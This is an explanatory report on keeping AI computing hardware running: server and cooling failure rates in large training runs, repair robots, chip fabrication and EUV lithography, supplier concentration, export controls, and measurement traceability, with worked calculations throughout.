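Many of the newest AI servers are liquid-cooled. Pumps push treated water, often mixed with glycol, through metal plates on top of the processors and then through a heat exchanger. Software adjusts the flow, switches to a standby if a pump fails, and shuts servers down when they get too hot or a sensor detects a leak. Technicians test the coolant for corrosion and bacteria, top it up, change clogged filters and replace worn pumps, seals and hoses. The channels in the plates are very narrow, so neglected coolant can eventually block them.

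Power supplies are easier to replace. Most servers have at least one more than they need, so the others carry the load when one fails, and a technician can swap the failed one without switching the server off. The backup batteries need regular testing and eventual replacement.

### Why long training runs fail so often

Availability is the share of time that a machine is working:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

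MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average time a machine works before it fails. MTTR is the mean time to repair it. Suppose a server works for 300 days between failures. If repairs take 2 days, its availability is 300/302, or 99.3 percent. If waiting for a part stretches the repair to 30 days, availability falls to 300/330, or 90.9 percent. In a hall of 1,000 of these servers, about 91 would be out of service on average instead of 7, even though the servers fail no more often.

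A training run needs all of its servers at once. If a run uses 1,000 servers and each is available 99.3 percent of the time, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is about 0.1 percent, so operators keep spares. Larger runs are also interrupted more often. If servers fail independently and any failure stops the run, the average time between interruptions is a single server's average time between failures divided by the number of servers.

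Meta's training of Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is the best-known example. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78 percent came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The overall rate was equivalent to only about one interruption every six years for each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. According to an estimate cited in *MCCL* (2026), network link failures alone would stop a run of that size within half an hour, even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average.

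Meta still spent over 90 percent of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention. That count covers only the work of keeping the run going. Technicians would also have had to repair the broken servers that software had removed from the run.

### Failure rates since Llama 3

GPU servers fail orders of magnitude more often than ordinary cloud servers, according to a study cited in *TrainMover* (2024). The table compares failure rates for the Llama 3 training run, a later Meta run and Lablup's cluster, which uses Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Most of the rates are calculated from the published counts, counting eight GPUs per server.

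| Source | GPUs | Time between failures | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures at the same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days | 4.9 | 23 minutes |

Meta's later run was about 40 percent more reliable per server than the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU computation had been the top cause of interruptions, but it fell to 7.4 percent of them after engineers dealt with specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory became the largest cause, at 22.9 percent. Lablup's 17 failures in 55 days, some of which were only slowdowns, are too few to tell whether B200s are less reliable, although its failure rate looks worse.

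Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as expected from their smaller run. The extra switches and links that join several buildings may be part of the reason. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, partly because so many GPUs had to set up their connections again. A 10-minute recovery left only 8 of every 18 minutes for training, an availability of 44 percent. Meta's engineers then divided the GPUs into groups, so that only the group with the fault has to restart while the others continue. In their tests, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 percent.

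*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's ByteRobust system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months and kept a 9,600-GPU training job productive 97 percent of the time. The failure count probably covers many other jobs as well. If all the failures had hit that one job, it would have stopped every three and a half minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 97 percent productive time.

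Better software can therefore make failures much less disruptive, but it can't repair hardware. On Lablup's cluster, automatic restarts succeeded in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, though manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5 percent of the time. Typical downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, but 12 series is a small sample. Lablup's three spares would have lasted about ten days if every recorded failure had permanently disabled a server.

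### A data centre without repairs

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet permanently loses 6 percent of its remaining servers each year and nobody replaces them. After t years the share still working is

0.94ᵗ

which falls to one half after about 11 years, because ln(0.5)/ln(0.94) = 11.2. That would be a surprisingly long life, but the figure of 6 percent assumes that most faults are temporary or that somebody repairs them. If IBM's 2 to 5 percent a month means that share of its servers, and nobody repaired any of them, half the fleet would be gone in between 14 and 34 months. Software could bring some of those servers back with a restart, so the true answer for an abandoned fleet probably lies somewhere between these figures and 11 years.

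The calculation also holds only if the surviving servers keep their network, cooling and power. A failed rack switch can cut off a whole rack of healthy servers. A loss of cooling can stop a whole hall and leaves little time to react. The physicist Slava Turyshev calculates that the electronics in a proposed 5 kW orbital computing module would overheat in just under a minute, according to Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*.

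Data centres install duplicate machines to guard against failures, but this protection depends on repair. Suppose a hall has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each lasts five years on average. The first failure comes after 2.5 years on average. If a technician replaces the failed pump within three days, the chance that the other fails before then is about 3 in 1,825, so the hall loses both pumps only about once in 1,500 years. If nobody replaces it, the other pump lasts another five years on average, so cooling stops after an average of 7.5 years.

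Suppose the hall depends on four such pairs, say pumps, chillers, power units and main switches. Without repairs, the first complete failure of a pair would come after about 2.9 years on average. A fleet losing 6 percent of its servers a year would still have over 80 percent of them by then. These figures assume that failures are independent. Dirty coolant or a leak could disable both pumps at once and stop the hall even sooner.

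Records from working data centres can understate this danger. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, but people were maintaining the cooling systems in those data centres.

### Microsoft's underwater trial

Microsoft's Project Natick came closest to a real test of an unattended data centre. In spring 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel container 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The container held 12 racks and 864 servers, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Nobody touched the servers until Microsoft retrieved the container on 9 July 2020.

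The submerged servers failed less often than those on land. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports six failures among 855 submerged servers, or 0.7 percent, and eight among 135 on land, or 5.9 percent. (CRN gives a slightly higher total.) Both groups used the same components, according to AIwire (2020), so the difference doesn't come from better servers. With so few failures, the size of the advantage is uncertain. Microsoft announced an eightfold advantage, but a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 3 times to about 24 times.

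Microsoft suspected that the main reasons were the nitrogen filling the container, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people to bump into the equipment. The second explanation fits what Hong and colleagues found about technicians disturbing cables. But the trial changed both conditions at once, so the failure counts don't show how much each one contributed.

Microsoft's undersea trial showed that sealing servers away from people can reduce the number of repairs, but the result is more encouraging for ordinary servers than for those that train AI. The trial used cloud servers with programmable chips to speed up some tasks, and they did not have to work in step for weeks on one training run. Two years was also too short to see many parts wear out, and people on shore still maintained the power and data supply. Microsoft has since shelved the project.

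### What repair robots can do

If robots could replace parts, data centres would not have to rely on spares alone. As of autumn 2026, robots do some simple jobs in working data centres, but most robotic repair is still being trialled. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises the fullest account, which is about Meta and draws on WIRED's interviews with current and former employees.

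| Task | Company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving heavy racks and tracking inventory | Meta | In use at several sites |
| Pressing a power button on remote command | Meta | In use at some sites |
| Swapping network cables | Meta | Two robots on trial in Iowa since June 2025 |
| Cutting and restoring power to servers | Meta | On trial |
| Reseating components | Meta | On trial in Ohio |
| Reseating and cleaning optical transceivers | Microsoft | Prototypes in 2024 |
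| Fitting power bars and cables to new server trays | Nvidia and Foxconn | Factory tests |
| Swapping servers in a cable-free rack | SoftBank | Company announcement in 2025 |

Meta's cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. One employee guessed that a successful version, which does not yet exist, could take over up to 80 percent of some people's workload. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had plenty of pilots but "no provable working solution". Still, the machines have improved since earlier trials around the industry, in which robots sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks, according to Bai (2026), in *Meta prova i robot nei data center*.

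One of Microsoft's prototype robots slips a gripper between the cables and pulls out a transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from the fibre, cleans both and puts them back together. The job takes a few minutes, including an inspection that covers eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. If the robot can't confirm that a part is clean, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues grade automation from level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to level 4, where robots make every repair without supervision. They place their own work between levels 2 and 3. Their main difficulty was the variety of transceivers, since a large cloud company uses tens of designs among densely packed cables. They have not yet tried to automate laying new fibre.

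Nvidia and Foxconn have published success rates, which are rare in this field, for robots that assemble GB300 test trays in a factory. A factory is a more controlled setting than a crowded rack in a working data centre. According to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»*, the robots correctly fitted a power bar, with screws at 16 points, just over 95 percent of the time, against a target of 99.5 percent. They fitted cable connectors correctly 90 to 95 percent of the time. If that rate applies to each cable separately, all four cables in a tray would go in correctly only 66 to 81 percent of the time. The robots also took 40 seconds per cable, while the target is 72 seconds for all four.

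It may be easier to change the hardware than to build a robot as dexterous as a technician. Robotics & Automation News reports that SoftBank says its rack has no cables, so robots can install and remove whole servers. Turyshev's orbital design puts processors and memory in modules that a machine could change like cartridges. A robot in such a data centre could replace a whole unit instead of repairing it on the spot, but this would waste the unit's working parts unless somebody repaired it elsewhere.

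New buildings could adopt this approach fairly easily, but existing ones would need a lot of new equipment. Standard modules also solve only part of the problem on Earth. None of the trials in the table covers replacing a coolant pump, mending a leaking pipe or changing a large power unit. If nobody maintained that shared equipment, a whole hall could stop while most of its servers still worked.

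## Making chips and the machines that make them

Technicians can replace a failed accelerator with a spare, but they can't repair the chip inside it, so keeping a fleet of AI computers running depends on a continuing supply of new chips. People in a modern fab rarely touch the wafers. They work mostly on the machines, many of which need regular support from the firms that built them. ASML is the only firm that builds the machines that print the finest patterns.

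### From wafer to accelerator

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs. A fab builds chips on it one layer at a time, repeating roughly the same cycle of steps for each layer. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes most of these steps.

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, such as a metal or an insulator.
2. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a material that changes chemically in light.
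3. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the photoresist from a mask, the master copy of the pattern.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern and wash part of the photoresist away.
5. Reactive gases etch the film wherever the photoresist no longer covers it.
6. For some layers, a machine fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts.
7. After other machines strip off the remaining photoresist, a polisher may grind the surface flat for the next layer.

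The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, first to build the transistors and then the copper wiring above them. The whole process can take six months. EUV machines print only the most intricate layers. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a longer wavelength, print most of the others.

At the end, fine probes touch each chip on the wafer and software records which ones work. A saw then cuts the wafer up, and the good chips go to packaging. In a typical AI accelerator, the processor sits beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin piece that carries very dense wiring between them. Each stack consists of thinned memory chips with vertical connections through the silicon. The assembly is mounted on a substrate, a small multilayer board whose insulating layers are made from a special film. It then goes through a final test.

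Mistakes in packaging are expensive because they waste parts that already work. If a package has one processor and eight memory stacks, and each of the nine attaches correctly 99 percent of the time, about 91 percent of packages (0.99⁹) will work. The other 9 percent may waste good processors and good memory.

### How defects limit output

Yield is the share of chips that work. The simplest model of it assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres and the wafer has D fatal defects per square centimetre, the average chip has A × D defects. The chance that a chip has none is

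Y = e^(−A × D)

The main chip of an AI accelerator can measure 8 square centimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, its yield is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent. If the defect density doubles to 0.2, the yield drops to 20 percent. About 65 whole chips of this size fit on a wafer, so the number of good ones falls from about 29 to 13, for almost the same cost. The same change would reduce the yield of a 1-square-centimetre chip only from 90 percent to 82.

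The model underestimates the yield of large chips, because real defects tend to cluster and a cluster may ruin one chip instead of five. Designers also include spare circuits, and manufacturers sell some chips with the faulty parts switched off. Still, the formula shows why fabs work so hard to reduce defects even slightly.

That work is slow because a change at one step may cause a defect that appears hundreds of steps later. Engineers can simulate some of these interactions, but they still have to run real wafers and wait for the results. Inspecting the wafers along the way shortens the wait. ASML claims that its newest electron-beam inspection system can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of the line.

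### What the fab does by itself

Wafers travel through the fab in sealed pods, usually 25 at a time, carried by small vehicles on ceiling tracks. Factory software assigns each pod to its next machine. It has to balance urgent orders against the need to keep machines busy, and keep waits within set limits, since some surfaces spoil if the next step comes too late. The track can also extend between buildings. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a bridge that carries wafers automatically between two fabs of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

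Software also makes many of the small adjustments that engineers once made by hand. After lithography, a tool measures how well the wafer's new layer lines up with the one below, and a program corrects the lithography machine's settings for later wafers. According to ASML, lithography is the only step at which the fab can make adjustments chip by chip.

People are needed when software can no longer compensate for changes in a machine. In an etching machine, for example, residue builds up on the chamber walls and gradually changes the etching rate. The software can compensate for a while by etching slightly longer. Once the drift passes a set limit, the software takes the machine out of production and sends the waiting wafers elsewhere. A process engineer then works out whether the cause is the chamber, the gas supply, a sensor or an earlier step. If the chamber is at fault, a technician opens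 it, cleans it or replaces the worn parts, then closes it and pumps out the air. The machine returns to production only after test wafers show that it performs like comparable machines.

Repairing a breakdown is similar but may require a part that the fab doesn't have or a specialist from the toolmaker. To do this work without people, a fab would need robots that could open hundreds of kinds of machine and handle seals and ceramic rings without shedding particles. It would also need a way to diagnose faults that its sensors don't detect. Moving wafers is far easier to automate because it involves repeating the same movement between fixed points millions of times.

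### Inside an EUV machine

The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the width of the smallest feature. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process, and engineers have lowered it over decades. With k₁ at 0.3, the best DUV machines (193 nanometres, NA 1.35) can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. An ordinary EUV machine (13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) can print features of about 12 nanometres, and the newer "High-NA" machines (NA 0.55) about 7.

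The machine makes its light from tin, because no lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each roughly a third as wide as a human hair. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma so hot that it radiates extreme ultraviolet light. A curved mirror collects the light and directs it into the rest of the machine.

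Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70 percent of the light. One set of mirrors directs the light onto the mask, which reflects it to a second set that shrinks the pattern onto the wafer. After eleven such reflections, about 2 percent of the light (0.7¹¹) is left, so the source has to be very powerful, and even a slightly dirty mirror slows production.

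The mask and the wafer move past the light in step, and the machine must align each layer with the previous one to within a few nanometres or better. ASML's current standard model processes at least 220 wafers an hour. The High-NA machine weighs 150 tonnes, is 14 metres long and costs $350 million, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

### Why nobody else sells one

ASML designs and assembles the machine but buys its most difficult parts. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany makes the mirrors, and another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser that hits the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. It also depends on rare-earth magnets, and it began preparing for Chinese export restrictions on them in early 2024.

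Zeiss and Trumpf are about as hard to replace as ASML. *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*, a post on LightSource's company blog, says that extra assembly halls would not raise output unless mirror coating, lasers, light sources, field engineers and spare parts all grew with them. That seems right, but the post's estimate of a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade already looks low compared with ASML's own plans.

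Rivals would have to reproduce this group of suppliers and then spend years learning in customers' fabs. ASML introduced its present EUV family in 2013 but shipped the first machine for high-volume production only in 2018. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that once led the lithography market, dropped out of EUV and now compete with ASML in older types of machine. Chipmakers also buy only a few dozen EUV machines a year, so a second supplier would have to recover enormous development costs from a handful of customers who already have a machine that works.

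*China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an older study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that Chinese toolmakers also struggled to find fabs willing to test their new tools. A new tool needs years of testing in a working fab to reach the yield and speed that chipmakers demand, but a fab has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven tool while it can buy a proven one.

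Export controls have since given Chinese fabs that reason. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. A machine that makes them reliably is probably still years away.

### Who makes the chips, the memory and the packages

Four of the inputs to an AI accelerator come from very few firms. The memory and packaging shares below are Akimitsu's, from July 2026, and his index for memory fits a split of 57, 22 and 21 percent. The other two shares are common industry estimates that depend on what counts as a "leading-edge" chip or processor-grade film.

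| Input | Largest supplier | Approximate share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 57% | Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Specialist packaging firms, Intel, Samsung |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto (Japan) | over 95% | Sekisui Chemical |

TSMC makes the processors and usually joins them to memory, so a long stoppage there would interrupt both steps. Samsung and Intel also have EUV machines and skilled staff, but engineers would have to adapt a design made for TSMC to either firm's process and test it again, which can take a year or more.

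Memory production is less concentrated, but a shortage can still hold up AI chip production. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dean and Patel, 2025) cites a projection that China would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it couldn't make enough high-bandwidth memory. The insulating film used in chip substrates comes from Ajinomoto, a company best known for food seasoning, which developed it from its work on amino-acid chemistry. The film costs very little compared with an accelerator, but a substrate maker can't quickly switch to another because the replacement has to bond, expand and insulate in almost exactly the same way.

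Shortages were spreading to other cheap inputs by mid-2026. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) lists the glass fabric and copper-clad laminate in circuit boards, and the valves and ceramic parts inside chipmaking tools.

### The Taiwan earthquake of April 2024

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien on Taiwan's east coast. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are on the other side of the island, where the shaking was weaker. The company evacuated some of them. It later told investors that more than 70 percent of its tools were working again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The fabs did not lose power, and no EUV machine was damaged.

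TSMC had to scrap some of the wafers then in production. It didn't say how many, but it estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million, and expected to make up most of the missing output within the quarter. A wafer near the end of production may have been through months of processing, and a fab that loses one has to start again with bare silicon. Repairing the tools therefore doesn't restore deliveries at once, unless the fab has spare capacity or finished stock.

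This good result owed much to preparation. TSMC had designed its fabs and trained its staff for earthquakes, and it had plenty of people on hand to check and restart the tools. But the earthquake was a fairly mild test. A weaker one in January 2025, much closer to TSMC's southern fabs, cost the company more, about NT$5.3 billion. Neither event shows how long it would take to replace a fab that had lost its EUV machines or its building.

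### Keeping the tools running

A chipmaking tool needs regular servicing from its manufacturer for as long as it runs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching, deposition and coating tools, station field service engineers full-time at customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and swap parts. Replacing a worn-out laser in a DUV machine takes at least one ASML engineer, and the new laser usually comes from Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan.

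Servicing also includes software updates, which correct faults and keep the machine's settings close to optimal, and upgrade packages, which can make an old machine faster. ASML earned €8.2 billion from maintenance and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), the installed High-NA machines are available almost 90 percent of the time. Even at 90 percent, each machine would be out of use for 2.4 hours a day, long enough for 420 wafer exposures at the latest model's rated speed of 175 wafers an hour.

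With enough care, lithography machines can last for decades. About 95 percent of the systems that ASML sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of a model that it launched in the early 1990s. Keeping that model running until at least 2035 has become a development project. Some of its electronic parts are no longer made, suppliers have ended their support, and engineers who know the machine are retiring. ASML has had to recover lost documents, reverse-engineer its own parts and redesign circuit boards. To avoid building new machines, an unattended industry would have to do the same for every kind of tool in the fab.

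### How long fabs can run with less support

China offers the best evidence of what happens when toolmakers provide less support. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, from servicing tools in China's most advanced fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron have continued to service tools there, but current rules allow ASML to provide only basic support for the more advanced machines, and no large upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Independent suppliers and engineers have responded by supplying wafer stages, optical parts and sensors.

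SMIC has kept producing under these limits. SemiAnalysis found that it had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main chip in Huawei's AI processors. China has no EUV machines, so SMIC prints the finest layers with DUV machines in several passes. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that this costs more and lowers the yield. Each extra pass brings another chance of a defect or a misplaced edge. Evidently a fab can run for years without official service for many of its etching, deposition and inspection tools. There is no such evidence for lithography tools, because ASML never stopped servicing them.

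The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, 2026), a bill now before Congress, would end the servicing of tools at leading Chinese chipmakers. The ban would cover spare parts and technical support at five companies and all their affiliates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington imposed its own. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

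Predictions of what would follow vary. Paul Triolo, an American expert quoted in BusinessLIVE's *US calls on Dutch firm to join its chip war with China* (2024), expected a decline over weeks or months. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives an unsourced estimate that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

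ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would suddenly stop, because most of the field engineers in China are Chinese and the fabs could hire them if ASML left. Getting parts would be harder, though a Chinese firm, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacement lasers, and fabs could strip some machines to keep others running. Two years earlier, BusinessLIVE reported no known alternative source for either the lasers or the lenses.

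The formula for how long a stock lasts also applies here, but to each part separately. Suppose a fab holds a year's worth of every spare part, loses its whole official supply and can find 40 percent of its needs elsewhere. The stock lasts 12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 months, but only 12 months for a part that nobody else makes. A machine stops as soon as any essential part runs out. This is a reason to expect the number of working machines to decline slowly, with the date of the last failure depending heavily on how many machines the fab is willing to strip for parts. Nobody has tried this, though, so confident predictions of dates deserve little trust.

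### Why export controls are possible

Governments can restrict these tools because so few firms make them. If many countries sold EUV machines, a Dutch ban would mostly help the other sellers. But when the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, the buyer had no other supplier. The sponsors of the MATCH Act make the same point when they refer to "chokepoint" equipment, which the press release *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) defines as equipment that rivals can't build themselves.

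The Dutch and Japanese tools contain some American technology, and under the Foreign Direct Product Rule the US government claims authority over foreign products made with such technology. The Dutch government has formally rejected the MATCH Act's use of this claim and insists on deciding its own export policy. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full servicing ban could cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue.

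Controls also give the excluded country a stronger motive to build its own tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China wanted independence from foreign toolmakers long before the controls expanded. The controls have probably made this easier in one respect, by giving Chinese toolmakers the willing customers they used to lack. The March draft of the MATCH Act seems to reflect this, since it names Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA and AMEC alongside the chipmakers.

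### Could AI or money speed up production?

Suppose AI systems could do all the office work in the chip industry, including planning new fabs, designing tools and analysing defects, at ten times human speed. Chip output would arguably grow only modestly faster. Builders would still have to pour concrete, Zeiss would have to polish and coat mirrors, and each experimental wafer would take weeks or months to pass through the fab.

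A rough calculation shows how strong this limit can be. If office work took a quarter of the time needed to add capacity (an invented figure), doing it ten times faster would cut the total time to 0.75 + 0.25/10, or 77.5 percent of what it was, and raise the pace by 29 percent. Even instantaneous office work would raise the pace by only a third. The result depends heavily on the assumed share. If office work took half the time, the same tenfold speedup would raise the pace by 82 percent.

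The calculation leaves out the important possibility that better analysis could get more chips from the same machines. Halving the defect density in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the yield of a large chip from 45 to 67 percent, which means about 50 percent more working chips with no new tools. A mature process has less room for such gains than a new one, and engineers still need real wafers to find them. But very capable AI might plausibly bring these gains sooner.

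Dean and Patel reply differently, arguing that the chip industry has spent surprisingly little on its factories compared with what AI companies now pay for chips. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, or $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so its share of a year's investment was $6 billion, and from that it was on course for about $200 billion in revenue in 2025. Nvidia could pay for whole new generations of fabs. They also warn against underrating "the elasticity of supply" of data-centre components in general.

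Recent events partly support them. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026. If it then increases capacity by 30 percent twice, it will be able to make about 110 in 2028. The model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the current one. Together, these changes would give the machines made in 2028 2.8 times the total exposure capacity of those shipped in 2025. Upgrades to machines already in fabs can add capacity sooner.

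Yet ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers are already asking about machines for 2030. Heise reports that chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the lithography machine arrives. Money and expertise can relieve the bottleneck over several years, but they can do much less to raise next year's output. A sudden advance in AI would face the same delay, so for the first year or two most of the extra chips would have to come from making better use of existing fabs, toolmakers and field engineers.

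## Measuring, calibrating and keeping time

Getting more working chips out of existing fabs depends on noticing small errors before they ruin many wafers. Fabs do this with automatic instruments, but the instruments drift, so somebody has to check them against a more reliable reference. The clocks in telephone networks and power grids also drift and need the same kind of check. An automated system could keep thousands of instruments in agreement with one another without establishing that any of them was right.

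### Correcting a tool by a few nanometres

Heat or wear can shift a chipmaking tool's results by a nanometre, about the width of five silicon atoms. Software compensates for this drift in a loop. If a line on the chip should be 20 nanometres wide, an instrument measures the line at several points on a sample of wafers, and the software compares the average with the target. The software then changes the exposure or etching time, and measurements of the next wafers show whether the change worked.

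The software usually corrects only part of the error each time, because some of it may be chance. If g is the share it corrects, and the setting is expressed as the line width it should produce, then

new setting = old setting − g × (measured width − target)

With g at 0.5, a sudden error of 2 nanometres shrinks to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. A much lower g would let drift build up, and a much higher one would adjust the tool too strongly in response to random variation.

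This loop stops correcting when the measured width equals the target. If the gauge reads 1 nanometre too high, the software will make every line 1 nanometre too narrow, and the fab's records will show the lines exactly on target.

### The instruments and their makers

Optical instruments shine light on the wafer and analyse the reflected light. The wavelength is usually too long to show a 20-nanometre line directly, but software can work out the shape of a repeating pattern from how it reflects light. Other optical tools compare chips that should be identical and flag differences. Electron-beam instruments show much finer detail but cover far less area per hour, so fabs tend to use optical tools to find possible defects and then examine them more closely with electron beams.

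Masks need the most careful inspection, because a lithography machine prints a mask's defects on wafer after wafer. On an EUV mask, a flaw under the reflective layers can disturb the reflected light but be hard to see at wavelengths other than the one used for printing. *Actinic pattern mask inspection for high-NA EUV lithography* (Todoroki, Gondaira and colleagues, 2023) explains that inspecting the mask at the printing wavelength reveals every type of defect that would affect the print. Lasertec, the Japanese company that makes the inspection machine described in the paper, launched the first of its kind in 2019 and a faster model for fabs in October 2025 (Lasertec, 2025).

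KLA is the largest supplier of inspection and measuring equipment for fabs. *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (Castellano, 2026) gives it 73.8 percent of a $12.9 billion market in 2025, with Applied Materials second at 9.8 percent. Yole Group's *+15% in 2025* defines the market more broadly and puts it at over $18 billion, about 14 percent of all spending on fab equipment. KLA's revenue from this business, including servicing, was about $11 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which would be roughly 61 percent of Yole's total. The University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2026) assumes 60 percent. Even a 60 percent share would by itself give the market a concentration index of 3,600, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

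EUV mask inspection is even more concentrated. Lasertec and KLA together held 93.3 percent of the market in 2025, according to the market-research firm Global Market Insights. MarketPublishers, another market-research firm, says Lasertec takes two years to deliver a machine. A fab that lost its only inspection machine could print test wafers from each mask and inspect those instead, but this would take longer and use up time on the lithography machines. The leader in electron-beam tools is less clear. Applied Materials claimed in December 2022 to hold over half of that market, but Castellano regards such claims as selective marketing.

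### An error budget

Engineers keep an error budget, a list of everything that can put a feature in the wrong place or make it the wrong size, with an allowance for each. Independent errors partly cancel out, so engineers combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. Suppose, for illustration, that the lithography machine contributes 1.0 nanometre, distortion of the wafer 0.8 and the gauge 0.6. The total is

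√(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = √2.00 ≈ 1.4 nm

If the gauge drifts until it contributes 1.5 nanometres, the total becomes

√(1.0² + 0.8² + 1.5²) = √3.89 ≈ 2.0 nm

Even a modest change like this can matter, because chips fail at the extremes. If the totals are standard deviations of normally distributed errors, and a layer works when its error is within 5 nanometres in either direction, about one layer in 2,500 would fail at the lower total and about one in 90 at the higher. For chips with 20 such layers, the share in which every layer works would fall from 99 percent to 80 percent. Castellano values a pod of 25 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about $544,000, so the drift would cost roughly $105,000 per pod.

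The fab's engineers would probably not notice at first, because their routine charts come from the drifting gauge and the electrical tests may be weeks away. Eventually they would see yield falling on several products while every tool appeared to be within its limits. They might well suspect the lithography machine or a recent change of chemical before the gauge. To find the cause, they would have to measure a sample of known size, or cut a chip open and look at it under a more powerful microscope. By then, every wafer processed since the drift began could be affected.

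The square-root rule also assumes that the errors have separate causes. If one cause, such as a warm room, pushes all three errors in the same direction, they simply add up, and the first total is 2.4 nanometres instead of 1.4.

### From the fab's gauge to the speed of light

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to the International System of Units. For a line on a chip, the series typically looks like this.

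| Item | What people compare it with | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge in the fab | A reference wafer with features of known size | Fab technicians and the toolmaker's engineers |
| Reference wafer | A national laboratory's measuring microscope, or a standard calibrated on one | Makers of standards and calibration laboratories |
| Measuring microscope | The wavelength of a stabilised laser | Scientists at a national institute |
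| Laser | An atomic clock | The institute's time and frequency staff |
| National time scale | Clocks in other countries | The International Bureau of Weights and Measures |

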